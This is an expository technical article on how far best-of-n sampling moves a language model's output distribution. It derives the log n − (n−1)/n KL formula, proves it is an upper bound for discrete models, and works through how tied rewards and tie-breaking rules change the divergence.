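# How far best-of-n sampling moves a model: the log n − (n−1)/n formula, its limits and its corrections

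## Best-of-n sampling and the number reported for its divergence

Best-of-n sampling gets higher-scoring responses from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a scoring function rates each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how much this selection changes the distribution of responses with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many papers give its value as log n − (n−1)/n, which depends only on n and uses the natural logarithm. This formula is exact for certain idealised distributions, but for language models it is an upper bound that is often close and sometimes very loose.

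A language model, for this purpose, is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker for the end. Multiplying the token probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response. Sampling settings matter too. A low temperature, for instance, concentrates the draws on the likeliest tokens, and at temperature zero the model returns the same response every time. The *reference policy* is the model together with its settings, that is, the distribution from which the n responses come. ("Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that turns situations into actions, here prompts into responses.)

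A reward function takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It can be a program that checks an answer, but much of the literature uses a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They mainly used these models for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a summariser's weights so that its summaries score higher. They also tried a simpler method, which samples N summaries at temperature 0.7, scores them and keeps the best.

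Suppose a model, asked to name a grey cat, answers "Smoky" with probability 0.5, "Ash" with probability 0.3 and "Pewter" with probability 0.2, and the reward function gives these names 1, 2 and 3 points. With n = 2, best-of-n sampling returns Smoky only when both draws are Smoky, which happens with probability 0.5² = 0.25. It returns Pewter when at least one draw is Pewter, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It returns Ash with the remaining probability, 0.39. These three probabilities make up the *best-of-n policy* for n = 2. The model's weights don't change, but the procedure produces a new distribution over responses, and we can measure how far it diverges from the original.

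### KL divergence

Kullback and Leibler introduced their measure in 1951 as a way of comparing two probability distributions over the outcomes of the same experiment, as *On uncertainty and information properties of ranked set samples* (2013) recounts. Write π for the reference policy and πₙ for the best-of-n policy. Then

KL(πₙ ‖ π) = Σ πₙ(y) · log( πₙ(y) / π(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: draw a response from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it, and average over many such draws. For the cat names this comes to 0.36 · log(0.36/0.2) + 0.39 · log(0.39/0.3) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.141. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*; base-2 logarithms would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The log n formula at n = 2 gives 0.193, so in this tiny example it is already more than a third too high.

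KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping the two policies means averaging over responses from the reference policy, which for the cat names at n = 2 gives 0.150 instead of 0.141. As n grows, the best-of-n policy picks Pewter almost every time, and KL(πₙ ‖ π) rises towards a limit of log 5, about 1.61. The swapped version grows without limit, because the reference policy still answers Smoky half the time while the best-of-n policy almost never does. The log n formula applies only to KL(πₙ ‖ π).

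Each prompt has its own distribution over responses and so its own divergence, which can be reported for a single prompt or averaged over a distribution of prompts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines both, and published results usually concern the average. A request for a one-word answer and a request for an essay can have very different divergences at the same n, but the log n formula gives the same number for both.

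### Why researchers want the number

One reason to report the divergence is to show how much of the original model survives. Beirami and colleagues write that a small divergence from the reference policy is desirable because it implies that the reference policy's capabilities are largely intact. The same concern appears in reinforcement learning, where Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward during training. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and from drifting to outputs too unlike those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose also applies to best-of-n sampling, since a reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data.

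The other reason is to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling has one setting, n, while reinforcement learning has others, such as the weight on the KL penalty and the number of training steps, and there is no way to convert a batch of 64 candidates into a penalty weight of 0.05. Researchers therefore plot reward, or the rate at which judges prefer the new policy's responses, against KL divergence from the reference policy for both methods. The method with the higher curve improves more for the same divergence.

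Researchers can easily place a reinforcement-learning policy on that axis by sampling responses from it, computing each response's probability under the policy and the reference model, and averaging the log ratios. With best-of-n sampling, no network outputs the probability that the procedure will return a given response, because that probability depends on how much of the reference distribution scores below that response. The formula avoids this difficulty because it needs only n, which partly explains its popularity.

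### Where the formula came from

The mathematics predates its use on language models. The highest of n draws is an order statistic, and *Information properties of order statistics and spacings* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi, 2004) showed that the KL information between an order statistic and the data distribution is "distribution free", meaning that it is the same for any data distribution and can be computed from the uniform one. The paper used the probability integral transformation, which replaces each value with the fraction of the distribution at or below it. This produces a uniform distribution only when the original distribution is continuous, which later causes problems for language models because their outputs are discrete.

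Stiennon and colleagues introduced the formula to language models in an appendix. The appendix lists ten best-of-n policies, with N from 8 to 512, and gives a KL divergence for each, "computed analytically" as log N − (N−1)/N. The values are 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Two of the policies choose among 128 candidates from the same summariser, one using a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and the other a reward model with 6.7 billion. Both have a divergence of 3.9 nats because the formula doesn't depend on the reward. It doesn't depend on temperature either. The formula gives the divergence from the distribution that produced the candidates, here the summariser at temperature 0.7, though the column heading names only the summariser. The same appendix reports divergences between 1.8 and 19.0 nats for its reinforcement-learning policies.

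In April 2022 OpenAI published *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao about how to track a true objective while optimising a proxy for it. Goodhart's law is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Hilton and Gao use KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place. They illustrate this with a procedure that keeps sampling until a response falls in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so for the top 1% of responses it is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n sampling is roughly like taking a response from the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests log n as a first estimate. They give the exact value as log n − (n−1)/n.

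The post says the formula holds as long as the distribution "has no point masses", meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. This is true of a continuous quantity such as an exact height, but not of a language model, where every possible response is a finite string of tokens with positive probability. The post's own example of a sample space, "the set of possible question-answer pairs", consists of texts and so breaks the condition. The condition is also slightly too weak, because rewards can tie even when responses never repeat. If responses vary continuously but the reward is pass or fail, and half of them pass, best-of-n sampling can only move probability from the failing half to the passing half. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

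Later papers on language models used the formula without the condition. Beirami et al. name six works that state it as an equality. The earliest is by Stiennon et al., and the others include the OpenAI post and 2023 papers by Coste et al., Go et al. and Scheurer et al. Including the post is slightly unfair, since it stated the equality with a restriction.

Beirami and colleagues disproved the general claim in the first version of their paper, in January 2024, using a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore approaches log 2 from below, while log n − (n−1)/n keeps growing. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, more than four times the true value. Averages over prompts can be wrong for the same reason. If half the prompts in a test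 set behaved like this and the formula were nearly exact for the other half, the average divergence at n = 64 would be about 1.9 nats, compared with the formula's 3.17. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the true divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n for every prompt and every n.

Beirami and colleagues (2025) show that the formula is approximately right when every response is improbable relative to n. More precisely, n²δ should be far below 1, where δ is a ceiling on the probability of any single response. The version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 adds the remark that this assumption is "left implicit" in Hilton and Gao's derivation in the OpenAI post. Hilton and Gao do state a different condition, that there are no point masses (and no ties), which makes the formula exact but which language models never meet. The formula is still a good approximation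 if the point masses are all tiny, as they may well be for a model that writes long and varied responses. The post leaves the reader to get from the exact case to the approximate one, so it is fair to call that step implicit.

Some recent work uses the corrected relation. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), which compares best-of-n sampling with KL-constrained reinforcement learning as responses grow long, writes it with a "less than or equal" sign and cites a theorem for it.

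### What the formula gives

| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.0 |

Beyond the first few rows the correction term is practically 1, so the formula is approximately log n − 1. Each doubling of n therefore adds only about 0.69 nats, though it doubles the computation. The last row comes from the OpenAI post, where Hilton and Gao report that in settings such as summarisation they could typically take reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n sampling would take about 60,000 candidates for every prompt. One of the two final reinforcement-learning policies in Stiennon and colleagues has a divergence of 14 nats, which by the formula corresponds to about 3.3 million candidates. Because the formula is an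 upper bound, these counts are minimums, and on some prompts, such as the one for cat names, no number of candidates would reach 10 nats.

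## Deriving the formula from ranks

For language models, the formula log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound. It is exact in the continuous case without ties, and deriving it there shows where both terms come from. The derivation uses only the order of the rewards.

### From rewards to ranks

For a given prompt, the *rank* u of a response is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it does. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would write for that prompt. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring candidate, so it makes the same choice from ranks as from rewards. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls almost the same quantity the "calibrated reward", which differs only in counting a tie as half a win.

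Without ties, the rank of a single draw from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1. The responses with rank at most 0.3 are by definition the lowest-scoring 30%, so a draw lands among them with probability 0.3, and the same holds for any other cut-off. The ranks of n candidates are therefore n independent uniform numbers, and best-of-n sampling keeps the candidate with the largest.

The largest of n ranks is at most t only when all n are, which happens with probability tⁿ. This is the distribution function of the winner's rank. Its derivative, n·tⁿ⁻¹, is the density, meaning the probability per unit length near t. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of ranks near t by n·tⁿ⁻¹.

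The same factor applies to the responses themselves. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves this by symmetry. For best-of-n sampling to return a response y with rank u, one draw must produce y and the other n−1 must score lower, which they do with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winning one. Hence

πₙ(y) = n · uⁿ⁻¹ · π(y),

where πₙ(y) and π(y) are now densities. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start their analysis from the same expression.

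### The integral

Dividing by π(y) and taking logarithms gives the log ratio, log n + (n−1)·log u. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over responses from the best-of-n policy, whose ranks have density n·uⁿ⁻¹:

KL(πₙ ‖ π) = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · [ log n + (n−1)·log u ] du.

The density integrates to 1, so the constant log n contributes exactly log n. What remains is the mean of log u. Since n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the derivative of uⁿ, integration by parts gives

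∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du = [ uⁿ · log u ]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ uⁿ · (1/u) du = 0 − ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n.

The bracket vanishes at u = 1 because log 1 = 0. It also vanishes at the lower end, because uⁿ goes to zero fast enough to overwhelm the logarithm. Multiplying −1/n by n−1 and adding log n gives

KL(πₙ ‖ π) = log n − (n−1)/n.

At n = 1 the result is zero, as it should be, since the best of one response is just that response.

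For n = 4 the factor is 4u³:

| Rank u | Factor 4u³ | Log ratio, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 2.92 | 1.07 |
| 0.80 | 2.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −2.77 |

The mean of log u is −1/4, so the divergence is log 4 − 3/4, or 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats. Selection makes responses above rank 0.63 more likely and those below it less likely. The winner still falls below 0.63 about 16% of the time, and its log ratio is then negative. A simulation can check the result by drawing four uniform random numbers, keeping the largest as u, computing log 4 + 3·log u, and averaging over many repetitions.

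### What the two terms mean

The first term, log n, is the largest value the log ratio can take, because the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is greatest at u = 1, where it equals n. This ceiling can also be derived without ranks, in a way that works for discrete responses too. Best-of-n sampling can return a response only if one of the draws produces it, and n draws are at most n times as likely to produce it as one draw. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the ceiling to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. The model's error rate in comparing pairs of responses can be at most n times as high under the best-of-n policy as under the reference policy.

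The subtracted term, (n−1)/n, is the average amount by which the log ratio falls short of that maximum. The rough estimate in the OpenAI post, log n, assumes that the procedure returns only responses from the top 1/n of the reference distribution, but best-of-n sampling can also return lower-ranked ones. With n = 4, the probability that all four candidates fall below the top quarter, and so the winner does too, is 0.75⁴, or 32%. As n grows, the share of winners from outside the top 1/n approaches 1/e, about 37%.

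The factor reaches n only at the very top rank. At the lower edge of the top 1/n, it is about n/e for large n, so the log ratio is about 1 nat below its maximum. The shortfall grows at lower ranks. Its average is 0.5 nats for n = 2 and 0.75 for n = 4, and it never reaches 1.

### How much one response varies

The divergence is the average of the winners' log ratios, and individual log ratios vary widely around that average. Let U be the winner's rank. The probability that Uⁿ is at most t is the probability that U is at most t^(1/n), which is t. So Uⁿ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.

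Minus the logarithm of a uniform variable is a *standard exponential* variable. Such a variable exceeds any positive number s with probability e⁻ˢ, and its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Write E for −log(Uⁿ), which equals −n·log U. Substituting log U = −E/n into the log ratio gives

log ratio of the winner = log n − ((n−1)/n) · E.

Since E has mean 1, the average log ratio is again log n − (n−1)/n. Its standard deviation is (n−1)/n, which is close to 1 nat for all but the smallest n. Going from n = 64 to n = 64,000 raises the average by almost 7 nats but leaves the spread practically the same.

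The distribution of the log ratio is skewed because the ratio can't exceed log n but has no lower limit. For n = 64, the maximum is 4.16 nats and the average is 3.17. Half the winners have a log ratio above 3.48, and one in twenty has a log ratio below 1.21. About 1.5% have a negative log ratio, meaning that best-of-64 sampling is less likely to return those responses than a single draw from the original model.

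### The same calculation with exponential variables

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches the formula by comparing the largest of n independent standard exponential variables with a single one. The single variable has density e⁻ˣ for positive x. The largest of n is at most x with probability (1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ, so its density is n·(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹·e⁻ˣ. The factor e⁻ˣ cancels in the ratio of the two densities, leaving

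KL = ∫₀^∞ n·(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹·e⁻ˣ · log( n·(1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ⁻¹ ) dx.

Substituting u = 1 − e⁻ˣ, with du = e⁻ˣ dx, turns this into the integral over ranks.

The exponential variable is thus another way of writing the rank, x = −log(1 − u), where 1 − u is the share of reference responses that score higher. The top 1% of responses begins at x = log 100, or about 4.6. (The variable E in the previous calculation is different: it rescales the winner's rank as −n·log U, so it is large when the winner is poor.)

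To connect exponential variables with rewards, Mroueh uses a representation of order statistics that Alfréd Rényi published in 1953. It converts an exponential variable to a rank, and then to the reward with that rank. The result has exactly the distribution of a reward from the reference policy. The conversion never reverses the order of two values, so the largest of n exponential variables becomes the largest of n rewards. If the conversion is one-to-one, it loses no information, so the KL divergence between the distributions of the largest value and an ordinary one is the same for rewards as for exponential variables. With discrete responses, the conversion sends whole intervals to a single reward, and the divergence can shrink.

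### When the formula is exact

Mroueh gives conditions under which the divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n. There must be infinitely many possible responses. For each prompt, the distribution function of the reward must be continuous, which rules out ties, and strictly increasing, which rules out gaps in the range of rewards. No two responses to a prompt can share a reward, which makes the divergence between the two policies equal to the divergence between their reward distributions.

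These conditions are sufficient but stronger than the formula needs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* obtains the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ from a continuous reward distribution alone. The formula requires only that two independent draws have zero probability of receiving equal rewards. Suppose a response is the point where a dart lands, and its reward is its closeness to the centre of the board. All points on a circle around the centre have the same reward, so the reward doesn't identify the point. But two independent throws have zero probability of landing at exactly the same distance, so the ranks are uniform and the formula is exact. The formula also stays exact if there is a gap in the possible rewards. If no dart ever landed between 5 and 6 centimetres from the centre, the ranks would still run from 0 to 1 without a break.

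### Why the reward drops out

Neither the reward function nor the reference policy appears in the final integral. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any policy that reweights responses by an increasing function of their rank, the KL divergence from the reference policy is an integral over u alone. The divergence is therefore the same for every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues likewise show that, for continuous models, the distribution of the calibrated reward depends on neither the reference policy nor the reward model.

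The reward's scale makes no difference, because doubling every reward, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, leaves the ranks unchanged. Scale does matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Doubling the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty weight.

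The best-of-n factor uⁿ⁻¹ also has this exponential form if the reward is log u and the penalty weight is 1/(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when rewards never tie, the two policies coincide only if the reward is the logarithm of its own rank, up to scale and shift. For any other continuous reward, the two methods can favour different responses even when their divergences are equal.

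The divergence also doesn't depend on what the reward measures. Best-of-64 sampling has a divergence of 3.17 nats whether the reward function measures accuracy or assigns every possible response an arbitrary number, as long as the function produces no ties. The arbitrary numbers must be fixed in advance. If each candidate received a fresh random number, the procedure would pick a candidate at random and the divergence would be zero.

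Keeping the lowest-scoring response instead of the highest replaces u with 1 − u and leaves the integral unchanged. Balashankar and colleagues use this procedure, which they call worst-of-N, to model an attacker who samples repeatedly and uses the most harmful response. If the safety score has no ties, picking the safest of 64 responses and picking the least safe each move the policy by 3.17 nats.

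## Proving that the formula is an upper bound

The continuous derivation multiplies each response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's rank. For a language model, this can give a "probability" greater than 1. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best, so their ranks are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. At n = 4, the factor for the middle response is 4 · 0.9³ = 2.916, and multiplying it by 0.6 gives 1.75. A proof that covers language models has to start from the probabilities that best-of-n sampling produces.

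### The exact distribution

We assume for now that no two responses to a prompt have the same reward. The rank of y, written F(y), is the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. F(y) − F⁻(y) equals π(y), because no other response has the same reward as y.

The best of n draws scores at most as high as y only when all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the cases in which the best draw is y itself:

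πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For the three-response model at n = 4, the worst response has probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The middle one has 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.6480, and the best has 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439. The divergence is

0.0081 · log(0.0081/0.3) + 0.6480 · log(0.6480/0.6) + 0.3439 · log(0.3439/0.1),

which comes to −0.0293 + 0.0499 + 0.4248, or 0.445 nats. The log n formula gives 0.636.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling with a single draw, write the same distribution as a product. They sort the cases by which draw is the first to produce y. If it is draw number i, the i − 1 earlier draws must score strictly lower than y and the n − i later ones must score no higher. Adding up the cases gives

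πₙ(y) = π(y) · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹), where ρ = F⁻(y)/F(y).

The sum in brackets lies between 1 and n. It equals 1 for the worst response, where ρ is zero, and approaches n when y is so improbable that F⁻(y) and F(y) are nearly equal. Replacing the sum with n gives the continuous expression. For the middle response of the example, the sum is about 1.48, and replacing it with n = 4 produced the impossible 1.75.

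The exact distribution also shows the effect of applying best-of-n sampling to its own output. One round raises the cumulative probability F(y) to the power n, and a second round with m candidates raises the result to the power m. Two rounds of best-of-2 therefore produce the same distribution as one round of best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues use this to train in stages. Each stage imitates best-of-2 sampling from the previous stage's model, so they never have to imitate best-of-n sampling with a large n directly.

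### A proof by averaging

The proof by Beirami and colleagues compares the discrete model with a continuous one. The responses sit end to end on the line from 0 to 1, ordered from worst to best, and each takes up a length equal to its probability. Response y occupies the interval from F⁻(y) to F(y). A uniform random number lands in that interval with probability π(y), so picking the response whose interval contains the number is the same as sampling from the reference policy.

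Best-of-n sampling draws n such numbers. Better responses lie further to the right, so the largest number always falls in the winner's interval. The largest of n uniform numbers has density n·vⁿ⁻¹ at the point v. The area under this density between F⁻(y) and F(y) is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, which is the probability πₙ(y) found above. Dividing this area by the interval's width, π(y), gives πₙ(y)/π(y), so the ratio is the average of the density over the interval.

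Write d(v) for n·vⁿ⁻¹ and d̄ for its average over the interval of y. The contribution of y to the divergence is

πₙ(y) · log( πₙ(y)/π(y) ) = π(y) · d̄ · log d̄.

The function t·log t is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. For such a function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality). If the density were 0.5 on half of an interval and 1.5 on the other half, for instance, the average density would be 1, and 1 · log 1 is 0. Averaging t·log t over the two halves gives 0.13 instead. Hence d̄ · log d̄ is at most the average of d(v) · log d(v) over the interval, and multiplying by the width gives

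π(y) · d̄ · log d̄ ≤ ∫ d(v) · log d(v) dv, integrated from F⁻(y) to F(y).

The intervals cover the whole line without overlapping. Adding up the inequalities for all responses puts the true divergence on the left, and on the right the integral from 0 to 1, which the continuous derivation showed to be log n − (n−1)/n. So

KL(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

The bound holds for every real n ≥ 1, because no step of the proof requires n to be a whole number. The distribution F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is still defined for n = 2.5, for example, although it no longer describes choosing the best of n candidates. Beirami and colleagues note that methods for training a model to imitate best-of-n sampling use this extension.

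### The loss in each interval

The inequality can be turned into an equation, because what each interval loses is itself a KL divergence. Take an interval from a to b. Given that the largest of the n numbers landed there, its position has density p(v) = n·vⁿ⁻¹/(bⁿ − aⁿ). Given that a single uniform number landed there, its position has the constant density q(v) = 1/(b − a). Define the *interval loss* as the divergence between these two, weighted by the probability that the winner falls in the interval:

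gₙ(a, b) = (bⁿ − aⁿ) · KL(p ‖ q).

Writing out the logarithm of p(v)/q(v) and separating the part that depends on v gives

gₙ(a, b) = ∫ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv − (bⁿ − aⁿ) · log( (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a) ),

with the integral running from a to b. The first term is the interval's share of the log n formula, and the second is the response's contribution to the true divergence. Their difference can't be negative because no KL divergence is, which proves the bound again without Jensen's inequality. This is how Beirami and colleagues present it.

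Integrating by parts, as in the continuous derivation, gives the closed form

gₙ(a, b) = (bⁿ − aⁿ) · log( n(b − a)/(bⁿ − aⁿ) ) + (n−1)·(bⁿ·log b − aⁿ·log a) − ((n−1)/n)·(bⁿ − aⁿ),

where 0ⁿ·log 0 counts as zero. Summing over responses then gives an exact expression for the divergence:

KL(πₙ ‖ π) = log n − (n−1)/n − Σ gₙ(F⁻(y), F(y)).

For the three-response model at n = 4, the terms are:

| Response | Interval | πₙ(y)/π(y) | Contribution to true divergence | Interval loss |
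|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 to 0.3 | 0.027 | −0.0293 | 0.0052 |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.080 | 0.0499 | 0.1843 |
| Best | 0.9 to 1 | 3.439 | 0.4248 | 0.0014 |
| Total | 0 to 1 | | 0.4454 | 0.1909 |

The two totals add up to 0.6363, the value of the formula. The middle response accounts for almost all of the gap. Across its interval the density rises from 0.108 to 2.916, but the discrete model replaces these values with their average, 1.08. If a range of responses of rising quality filled the interval, best-of-4 sampling would favour the better ones, but it can't do this when the interval contains a single response.

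The worst response also has a wide interval, but it adds little to the loss because the winner seldom falls there. For an interval that starts at 0, the loss simplifies to bⁿ(log n − (n−1)/n), which here is 0.0081 × 0.636.

When n is at least 2, the density isn't constant on any interval, so every response with positive probability contributes a positive loss. The inequality is therefore strict for every language model. The total loss depends on how probable the responses are, especially those near the top of the ranking.

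### A proof by data processing

Mroueh derives the bound from the data processing inequality, the fact that applying the same map to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. For example, rounding everyone's height to the nearest metre can make two populations harder to tell apart but never easier. The map may also be random, as long as it works the same way for both distributions.

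The inequality follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. Let V be a number with one of two possible distributions, and let Y be the output when V goes through the map. The divergence between the two joint distributions of V and Y splits up in two ways:

divergence of V + average divergence of Y given V = divergence of Y + average divergence of V given Y.

The second term on the left is zero, because the map is the same in both cases. The second term on the right can't be negative. So the divergence of Y is at most the divergence of V.

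For best-of-n sampling, let V be either a single uniform number or the largest of n uniform numbers. The map returns the response whose interval contains V. A single number gives a draw from the reference policy, and the largest of n gives a draw from the best-of-n policy. The divergence between the two distributions of V is log n − (n−1)/n, so the divergence between the two policies can't exceed it.

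This argument discards the same quantity as the first one. It drops the average divergence of V given Y, which measures how much the distribution of the winning number's position within its interval differs from that of an ordinary draw. Weighted by the probability of each response, these divergences add up to the sum of the interval losses.

Mroueh starts from exponential variables instead of uniform ones, first converting each variable to a reward and then the reward to a response. When every response has a different reward, all the loss occurs in the first step. The second step matters when rewards tie.

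Beirami and colleagues say this result applies the "strong" data processing inequality, a refinement that specifies how much a given map must shrink the divergence. Mroueh's proof uses only the ordinary inequality.

### What each proof assumes

Beirami and colleagues assume that every response to a prompt has a different reward and that the number of possible responses is finite. They consider neither assumption very restrictive. Assuming finitely many responses is harmless, because language models in use have a maximum response length. Even without a maximum, the possible strings of tokens could be listed in sequence, their intervals would still fill the line, and the averaging argument would still hold.

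The first assumption is more doubtful, and Mroueh calls it strong and not usually met in practice. How often it fails depends on the reward function. A reward model that outputs a real number seldom gives two different texts the same score. But a program that marks answers right or wrong uses only two scores, so among three or more candidates at least two must tie. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* points out that such rewards are common in reasoning tasks.

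Mroueh replaces distinct rewards with a weaker condition, the existence of a "stochastic inverse". A distinct reward identifies its response, but when responses tie, one can only draw a response at random, with probabilities that depend on the reward. Mroueh requires the same random rule to work for both policies. Given the reward of an ordinary draw, it must produce a response distributed like the reference policy's, and given the reward of the winner, it must produce one distributed like the best-of-n policy's.

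If such a rule exists, the data processing inequality applies to both steps, from numbers to rewards and from rewards to responses, and the bound follows. This version places no restriction on the set of responses, so it covers image generators with continuous outputs as well as language models. It also covers reward functions that give only a few different scores.

### Ties and reward levels

Whether a stochastic inverse exists depends on how the procedure chooses among tied candidates. A *reward level* is the set of all responses to a prompt that receive the same reward. If the procedure ignores the content of tied candidates, for example by picking one at random or keeping whichever came first, then the returned response, given the winning level, is a draw from the reference policy restricted to that level. The stochastic inverse is then to draw from this restricted policy.

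The exact distribution follows directly. F(y) and F⁻(y) keep their definitions, but their difference is now the probability of the whole level. The winner falls in the level of y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, and y receives its usual share of that:

πₙ(y) = π(y) · ( F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ ) / ( F(y) − F⁻(y) ).

This matches the product that Sessa and colleagues derive for strictly ordered responses, so their expression also holds for tied rewards if best-of-n sampling keeps the first of the top-scoring candidates.

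The fraction in this expression is the same for every response in a level. All of them become more or less likely by the same factor, and their log ratios are equal. When the sum that defines the KL divergence groups responses by level, it becomes

KL(πₙ ‖ π) = Σ qₙ(ℓ) · log( qₙ(ℓ)/q(ℓ) ),

where the sum runs over reward levels ℓ, and q(ℓ) and qₙ(ℓ) are the probabilities of the level under the reference policy and the best-of-n policy. The divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their distributions over reward levels. It doesn't matter whether a level contains one response or a billion.

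*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves the same reduction for KL-constrained reinforcement learning. The optimal policy reweights responses by a function of their reward, so responses with the same reward keep their relative proportions. By the chain rule, the divergence between the policies therefore equals the divergence between their reward distributions. The argument works for any policy that reweights responses by their reward alone, including best-of-n sampling when ties are broken without regard to content.

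For a reward that is pass or fail, two levels remain. If a single draw passes with probability p, then all n draws fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and

KL(πₙ ‖ π) = (1 − (1−p)ⁿ) · log( (1 − (1−p)ⁿ)/p ) + (n−1)·(1−p)ⁿ·log(1−p).

Suppose the middle and best responses in the earlier example both pass and the worst fails. Then p = 0.7, and the divergence at n = 4 falls from 0.445 to 0.316 nats. Best-of-4 sampling now returns the middle response with probability 0.850 and the best with probability 0.142, the same six-to-one ratio as under the reference policy.

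### Breaking ties by content

Some procedures break ties by a second criterion, such as preferring the shorter response or the one with higher probability under the model. The returned response is then no longer an ordinary draw from its level, so the reduction to the original levels fails. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose the passing response with probability 0.1 is shorter than the other passing response. Preferring short responses ranks it first, which restores the original order of the three responses and the divergence of 0.445 nats. Preferring likely responses instead ranks the one with probability 0.6 first. The best-of-4 probabilities become 0.0081 for the failing response, 0.0175 for the less likely passing response and 0.9744 for the more likely one, and the divergence is 0.413 nats.

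Both rules amount to using a finer reward. For example, a reward could give 1 for passing and 0 for failing, then subtract a millionth of a point for every token. As long as responses stay below a million tokens, every passing response scores higher than every failing one, and among responses with the same result, shorter ones score higher. Best-of-n sampling with this finer reward picks the same candidate as it would with the original reward and ties broken by length. The proofs above therefore apply to the finer reward, and the log n formula remains an upper bound. Responses that also tie on length share a level of the finer reward, and the reduction works with those smaller levels.

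Splitting reward levels cannot lower the divergence, because a map can merge them again and, by the data processing inequality, no map increases divergence. Among all ways of breaking ties, ignoring content gives the smallest divergence. This follows from the chain rule, because every tie-breaking rule gives the same distribution over the original reward levels, and a rule that depends on content can only add divergence within them.

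Papers often treat the tie-breaking rule as a technicality. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) assumes that the best candidate is unique or that ties are "broken in a well-defined manner", and Sessa and colleagues allow any strict ordering of the tied responses. Either assumption is enough to prove the upper bound, but the true divergence depends on the rule, even when the rule has nothing to do with quality. For example, always picking the alphabetically first of the tied responses moves the model further from the reference policy than picking among them at random.

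Code that selects the first candidate with the maximum score breaks ties without regard to content if the candidates are in the order the model produced them. If earlier code has sorted them by likelihood, the same code breaks ties by likelihood.

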